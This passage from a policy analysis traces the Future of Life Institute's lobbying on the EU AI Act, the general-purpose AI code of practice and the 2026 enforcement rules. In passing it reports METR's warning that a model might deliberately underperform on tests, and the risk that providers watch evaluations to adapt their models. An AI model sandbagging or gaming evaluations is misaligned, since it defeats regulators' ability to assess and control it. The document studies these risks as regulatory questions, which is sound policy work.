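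The Parliament's position of June 2023 was milder. It dropped the high-risk label for general models and introduced a new category, foundation models, with its own duties in Article 28b. Providers would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, whatever the model's later use. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of their copyrighted training data. Sarah Chander of EDRi complained that this was much narrower than the earlier work on general-purpose systems.

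During the trilogues, Google asked for rules only on the most capable models, and only when people used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft wanted to delete the references to independent experts. Both companies wanted to remove the copyright disclosure. In October the negotiators considered a top tier for "very capable" models, which would undergo regular outside audits. Microsoft responded to the idea in a paper dated four days before the press reported it.

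The talks then stalled on 10 November because the three largest member states, Germany, France and Italy, refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. Euractiv (2023) obtained their counterproposal for codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. France had hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up whose adviser Cédric O was a former French digital minister, and Germany had hopes for Aleph Alpha.

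The deal of 9 December gave general-purpose AI (GPAI) models their own rules, separate from the four levels of risk. Every GPAI provider has to document its model, give information to the companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations).

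### FLI's demands of July 2023

FLI had sent the negotiators a list while they were still talking. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, made five main demands.

| FLI's demand | The Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One definition of GPAI that includes foundation models and generative AI | A single term, GPAI model, covers both | Adopted |
| Know-your-customer checks by GPAI providers | No such duty | Not adopted |
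| Conformity assessment by an outside body | Providers of systemic-risk models evaluate them; no outside certificate before release | Not adopted |
| No escape by disclaiming high-risk uses | GPAI model duties apply despite a disclaimer, but a disclaimer can still end a supplier's duty to help | Partly adopted |
| A new, independent EU agency | An AI Office inside the Commission | Partly adopted |

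FLI worried that developers could use the definition to evade duties. If foundation models carried heavier duties than models sold only as finished products, a developer could stay in the lighter class by denying European companies access to its model. FLI also disliked the Parliament's reference to training on "broad data at scale", since a developer might train a general system in a simulation. The final definition mentions large amounts of data as one case among others, so such a system could still qualify. The Act does sort GPAI models into two classes, but by capability, which a developer cannot change by choosing a different sales channel.

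Brakel and Uuk took the know-your-customer checks from banking. A developer would ask its business customers what they planned to build, check now and then that they were doing it, and cut off access if the use was dangerous. They noted that Microsoft had proposed a version for sensitive areas and that OpenAI also favoured it. The developer would learn its customers' business plans, so FLI proposed to forbid checks that gave the developer a competitive advantage.

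In the final Act, information mostly flows the other way, from the developer to the customer. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a resulting gap in which providers of ordinary GPAI models have no duty to monitor what happens after release, and providers and downstream companies don't have to tell each other about serious incidents. If the Belgian company discovered the prejudice in its model, the developer might never hear of it.

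FLI's most ambitious demand was for outside assessment. Before a model's release, an accredited body would examine the developer's quality management and technical documents, and auditors would test the model for dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons. The model could not go on sale without their approval. The Act contains no comparable requirement for GPAI models. Companies and the US government had both lobbied against fully independent experts, so the omission was a clear defeat for FLI.

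The disclaimer clause in the Council's text let developers avoid its duties by prohibiting high-risk uses. About fifteen associations asked in September 2023 for developers to keep that right, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). Under the final Act, a developer must meet the GPAI duties whatever its instructions say. But when a customer turns an AI system into a high-risk one, Article 25 exempts the original supplier from the usual duty to provide documents and technical help if it had clearly ruled out such a change.

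FLI wanted the agency to be independent, to discuss planned releases with developers and to give vetted researchers access to the models. The AI Office has central powers over GPAI, which were much of the reason FLI wanted an agency, but it is part of the Commission and answers to it.

### How much FLI caused

FLI was one of many groups with similar demands. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, Mozilla staff and other researchers published a brief against exempting GPAI, with more than 50 signatories (Hendrix, 2023, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*). The campaign group ControlAI also opposed an exemption. In the Parliament, the Greens and the Left had proposed classifying every system with undetermined uses as high-risk, which went further than FLI's demands. FLI took its argument about small firms largely from ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, and cited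 it.

FLI's demands in July 2023 did not include the main feature of the final rules, an upper tier set by training computation. It had supported the Council's approach of keeping GPAI in one class. In its trilogue paper, RCG, a smaller group concerned with global catastrophic risks, did ask for a separate class of frontier models with a computation threshold.

Lobbying records also do little to support FLI's case. By January 2023, MEPs had declared 28 meetings on AI with Google. FLI was not among the ten most frequent visitors, though nine meetings were enough to make that list. These figures miss a lot, because most MEPs could choose whether to report meetings, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting and were the audience for FLI's workshop, did not have to report any.

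FLI's influence was probably greatest before ChatGPT. In 2021 and 2022 few people in Brussels worked on general models, and FLI could supply them with definitions, draft articles and a reason to care. After November 2022, politicians had seen a general model for themselves, and the Parliament would very likely have included such models in the Act even if FLI had never opened an office. By then FLI had made some of the wording available, and the overlap between its definition and the Parliament's suggests that people used it.

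In November 2023, before the deal, Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the large technology companies had largely succeeded in keeping the requirements that foundation models needed out of the Act. The three governments might still have removed the binding duties entirely at that point, but they did not succeed, and the required summary of training data survived despite opposition from Google and Microsoft. The companies avoided mandatory outside audits of their models, however, and providers of specialised systems won the right to judge for themselves whether a product on the high-risk list posed a significant risk.

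## The code of practice, enforcement and the argument over influence, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act requires the provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it does not specify how. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), this left companies unsure whether they were complying and regulators unsure whether the companies' safety work was good enough. Technical standards usually settle such questions in EU product law, but nobody had written them for these models, so the Act left the detail to a code of practice. A provider that refuses to sign the code has to convince the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

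### Drafting the code

The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead four working groups, which started in October 2024. One group handled transparency and copyright. The other three handled the assessment, technical safeguards and governance of systemic risk, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts published a first draft that November and two more by March 2025, with a round of comments after each. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the code to 13 experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

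The code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright apply to all GPAI providers, and the one on safety and security applies to the handful of companies whose models have systemic risk. Such a company first writes a framework that explains how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each model, it then works out which systemic risks apply, tests for them, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if the remaining risk is too high. It has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, against theft. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model and notifies it of serious incidents.

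Every signatory with such a model has to examine four risks, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general-purpose AI code* lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and the manipulation of behaviour and opinion. Discrimination is not on the list, so a provider has to address it only if its own analysis identifies it as a systemic risk. If the American model behind the Belgian recruitment software is biased against Muslim applicants, its developer can follow the code without testing for that bias, as long as it has judged that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model.

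The European Commission lists Amazon and Anthropic among the signatories. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also committed to the code, and Meta declined.

### FLI's requests and the final text

FLI has little on the public record about the drafts of the code. None of the EU papers listed on its project page is about the code, but the newest dates from November 2024, the month of the first draft, so later submissions could be missing. FLI's clearest public requests are in *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), which it addressed to President Macron before the Paris summit that February.

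One request was that the code include the Seoul commitments, in which 16 AI companies promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks and set limits on the risks they would accept. The final code requires such a framework. The request was easy to grant because many of the companies concerned had already made these commitments.

FLI also asked the French hosts to persuade leading companies to accept independent third-party verification. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice*, reported in June that a late draft of the code kept outside evaluators and set conditions for using internal teams instead. The final code requires outside evaluators, with two main exceptions: the provider can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. This requirement goes further than the Act, which lets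 providers choose between internal and external testing, but falls far short of the outside approval before release that FLI had demanded in 2023.

FLI wanted governments to set "red lines" for five risks, which were autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The code lists weapons and cyberattacks by name, and most of the rest fits under loss of control. However, a red line is a prohibition, while the code lets providers release a model once they have judged the risk acceptable. FLI also presented its five risks as an emerging consensus among Chinese and Western experts, so the overlap is poor evidence that the drafters got them from FLI.

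Uuk's research from this period is broader than either list. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which he wrote with academic co-authors, has 13 categories, including environmental harm and structural discrimination. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), he and four colleagues asked 76 experts to judge 27 safety measures against four kinds of risk, including harmful bias and discrimination. The experts favoured incident reporting, outside audits before release and risk assessments before release. The code includes all three in some form, but its version of the audits is the weakest.

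The final code also included requests from other organisations. The Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the code reflects most of that group's recommendations. The Partnership took part in all four working groups and sent written comments on several drafts. FLI has published less evidence of any input to the text.

### Who got into the room

In the spring of 2025, before the code was finished, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of how the code was being drafted. It used confidential lobbying papers and interviews with participants, several of them anonymous. Its main finding was that the companies the code would regulate had separate access to the drafting through workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta,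 Apple and Amazon, made up nearly half of the reported guest list.

Some 350 other organisations could take part only through the working groups and crowded plenary meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through an app, where participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. The AI Office held a workshop for civil society only after the third draft. According to one participant, it told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

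Google had made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right about the numbers, since roughly ten times as many other organisations took part. But a meeting where nobody can speak offers less influence than a workshop with the people who write the text. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain took a milder view and saw the arrangement as a compromise. The Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society, but the office did so while giving providers direct access.

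The watchdogs also compared the drafts with what companies had asked for. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the compulsory risks to the optional ones, and the third draft did so. On copyright, a duty to carry out due diligence on other people's datasets became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. An anonymous source at an AI governance non-profit said the industry had also resisted outside evaluation, but far less strongly than the copyright rules.

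The lobbying papers make this stronger evidence than a similarity between texts alone, but it does not prove why the experts changed the draft. The experts' own reason for the change on fundamental rights was that developers cannot know all the later uses of a general model, so the companies that build on it should answer for those uses. Industry had made the same argument in 2022, and FLI opposed it then. Bertuzzi reported that the late draft companies received in June 2025 returned fundamental rights and democratic processes to the risk categories. The final list of compulsory risks did not include them.

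Another complaint was about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Insiders said they organised meetings and summarised written comments. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Accenture had bought Intellera, and all the big technology companies were paying members of the think tank CEPS. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the watchdogs that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem from a democratic point of view.

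FLI appears in the investigation as a critic of the Commission. Uuk said that the Commission was trying to be friendly to business but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech", and that the Trump administration was pressing the EU not to enforce its rules. The watchdogs first identified him by his post at FLI and then mentioned that he curates a newsletter on the AI Act.

### Rules for inspecting models and fining companies

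The GPAI duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. From then on, it can evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) describes the draft procedure, which the Commission published on 12 March 2026 and opened for comments for four weeks.

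FLI liked much of the draft. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, praised the Commission's plan to demand access to model weights and to everything a provider's own employees can see. He pointed to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which had only limited access when it examined OpenAI's o3. METR had warned that its set-up could not reliably detect a model that deliberately did badly on the tests. Uuk also supported letting the Commission make companies switch off logging, so that they could not watch its tests and adapt the model to them.

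He then made seven requests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, shows what became of them.

| FLI's request, April 2026 | Adopted rules, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stricter independence rules for outside experts, with public declarations of interest | Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission may dismiss them; no ban on joining a provider afterwards |
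| Interim measures at any stage, including against models already on sale | Only before proceedings open; models already on sale not mentioned |
| Confidentiality for companies that complain about a provider | No specific protection, only the general rule on confidential information |
| Grounds, procedure and maximum levels for periodic penalty payments | None |
| Published summaries of findings, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Neither |
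| Evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk | None |
| Access to the model both with and without its safeguards | No mention of versions without safeguards, but access to all the elements needed for the evaluation |

FLI got part of its first request and arguably part of its last. The final rules moved towards FLI's position by adding a duty for experts to declare their interests, which the draft lacked. Others may have asked for the same thing, and the Commission already had such a duty in its rules for the Act's scientific panel. The broad access powers were in the draft before FLI commented, so they don't count as a success for it. A business association, AI & Partners, had criticized them as inconsistent and wanted access limited to what was necessary and proportionate. The final text requires access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" but keeps the reference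 to employees' access. It also gives companies at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, instead of 14.

FLI's proposal on independence was initially more lenient about experts' past work than the Commission's draft, which told officials to take an expert's recent contracts into account. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. FLI accepted that AI has too few qualified evaluators for such a rule, and suggested allowing people to come directly from AI companies until August 2028. After that, a conflict of interest with any GPAI provider in the previous 12 months would exclude them. From the start, however, FLI wanted to ban experts from working for a provider for 12 months after their service. Its list of ties to declare covers research funding from the AI industry, but not grants from organisations that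 lobby on the Act, such as FLI itself.

The Commission can also appoint evaluators from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024) asked that a simple majority of the panel be enough for an alert. It argued that an alert does not by itself change a model's legal status, so a higher threshold would mainly slow warnings.

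### The Omnibus and the first months of enforcement

The Digital Omnibus on AI, by contrast, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* also lists two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the AI Office. FLI does not appear to have published a position paper on the amendment, and Uuk's remark about Big Tech came before the Commission proposed it. The delay hurts groups that care about recruitment, credit and policing more than it hurts FLI, which focuses mainly on general-purpose models, but that does not mean FLI supported it.

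The procedure for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page on the new version of the Future of Life Institute's site. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Prović (2025) had predicted in *From Code to Compliance* that the code's success would depend on political will and the institutions' capacity to enforce it. By early October, the German MEP Axel Voss was calling the Commission's enforcement inadequate.

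Fines are a poor measure of enforcement in these first months, because the Commission has to investigate, send preliminary findings and wait for the company's answer before it can impose one. Its fastest option is an interim measure, which can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law. The Commission's less visible work is hard to judge from outside because the rules contain no duty to publish the results of an evaluation. FLI's fifth request would have added that duty.

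### The critics and their targets

In its paper for the Paris summit, FLI wrote that the Act covers general-purpose AI "thanks in large part to the advocacy of FLI" and its partners. The footnote cites FLI's own project page. Critics have often assumed that FLI is influential and argued about whether its influence is harmful, but many of them are describing something larger than FLI.

In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. He contrasted the movement with a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights, and wrote that its focus on catastrophe was gaining influence over which risks come first. The article's public summary does not mention FLI.

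If Bertuzzi is right about the links, they matter because an office with limited staff has to choose what to investigate. But a link can be anything from a past grant to attendance at a few conferences. The AI Office needs people who can test models for dangerous capabilities, and many people with that skill have spent time around effective altruism, so ordinary recruitment could produce the same pattern. FLI advertises AI Office vacancies on its site, but no public evidence connects those notices to the officials Bertuzzi described. The four compulsory risks in the code fit the agenda he described, but the known lobbying to take discrimination off the compulsory list came from Google and Microsoft.

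AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights organisation based in Berlin, has made the fullest case against this way of thinking. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object mainly to the calculations behind longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. They argue that when even a 1 percent chance of extinction is multiplied by a practically infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any present injustice. The probabilities come from polls of experts about unprecedented events, so Müller and Spielkamp consider the precision false. They add that human rights violations could weaken democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against any grave threat. They consider this path to collapse comparably plausible and say longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model.

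Müller and Spielkamp name FLI as one of the influential organisations in AI policy, but their detailed example of influence is a fellowship from the funder Open Philanthropy that placed an adviser with a US senator. They also argue that companies like the focus on extinction because it threatens neither their business models nor their investors' returns.

That last point does not fit FLI's lobbying in Brussels. A power to keep a model off the market threatens revenue immediately, and FLI asked the Commission to widen it. The argument that existential risks distract from present problems is harder to answer. In late 2025, Uuk (2025) announced a co-authored philosophy paper that addresses it, *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, though the paper was not a reply to AlgorithmWatch in particular. FLI's April 2026 requests may be a better answer, since published findings and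 protection for complainants would help with discrimination as much as with catastrophe. Even so, FLI decides where its own money and staff go, and its recent submissions are about the most capable models.

A second AlgorithmWatch article, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), goes further and compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which fought regulation by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives talk up future dangers so that current ones look small and only they seem able to control the technology. His main example is the March 2023 call for a moratorium on new language models, which Musk and other executives signed but did not follow. He does not mention that FLI organised it. The executives' behaviour supports his suspicion about them, but it reveals little about FLI's motives.

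The opposite complaint is that FLI and its allies are "doomers" whose fears slow innovation. Technology executives and US officials use the word loosely for anyone who wants strict rules because of catastrophic risk. In the dispute over European law, their documented attacks are on the rules, and none of the following examples names FLI. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to innovation. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that regulation could "kill" the technology, and in April 2025 the US mission to the EU pressed for a pause in carrying out the Act.

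FLI had already answered this argument in its summit paper, written a few days before Vance spoke. The paper argued that people will adopt AI more slowly if they do not trust it, so weak rules have an economic cost too. Neither side has measured the effect it claims for the code. Most of the large American developers signed the code, which suggests that they found the final version acceptable, but they had also spent months getting it weakened.
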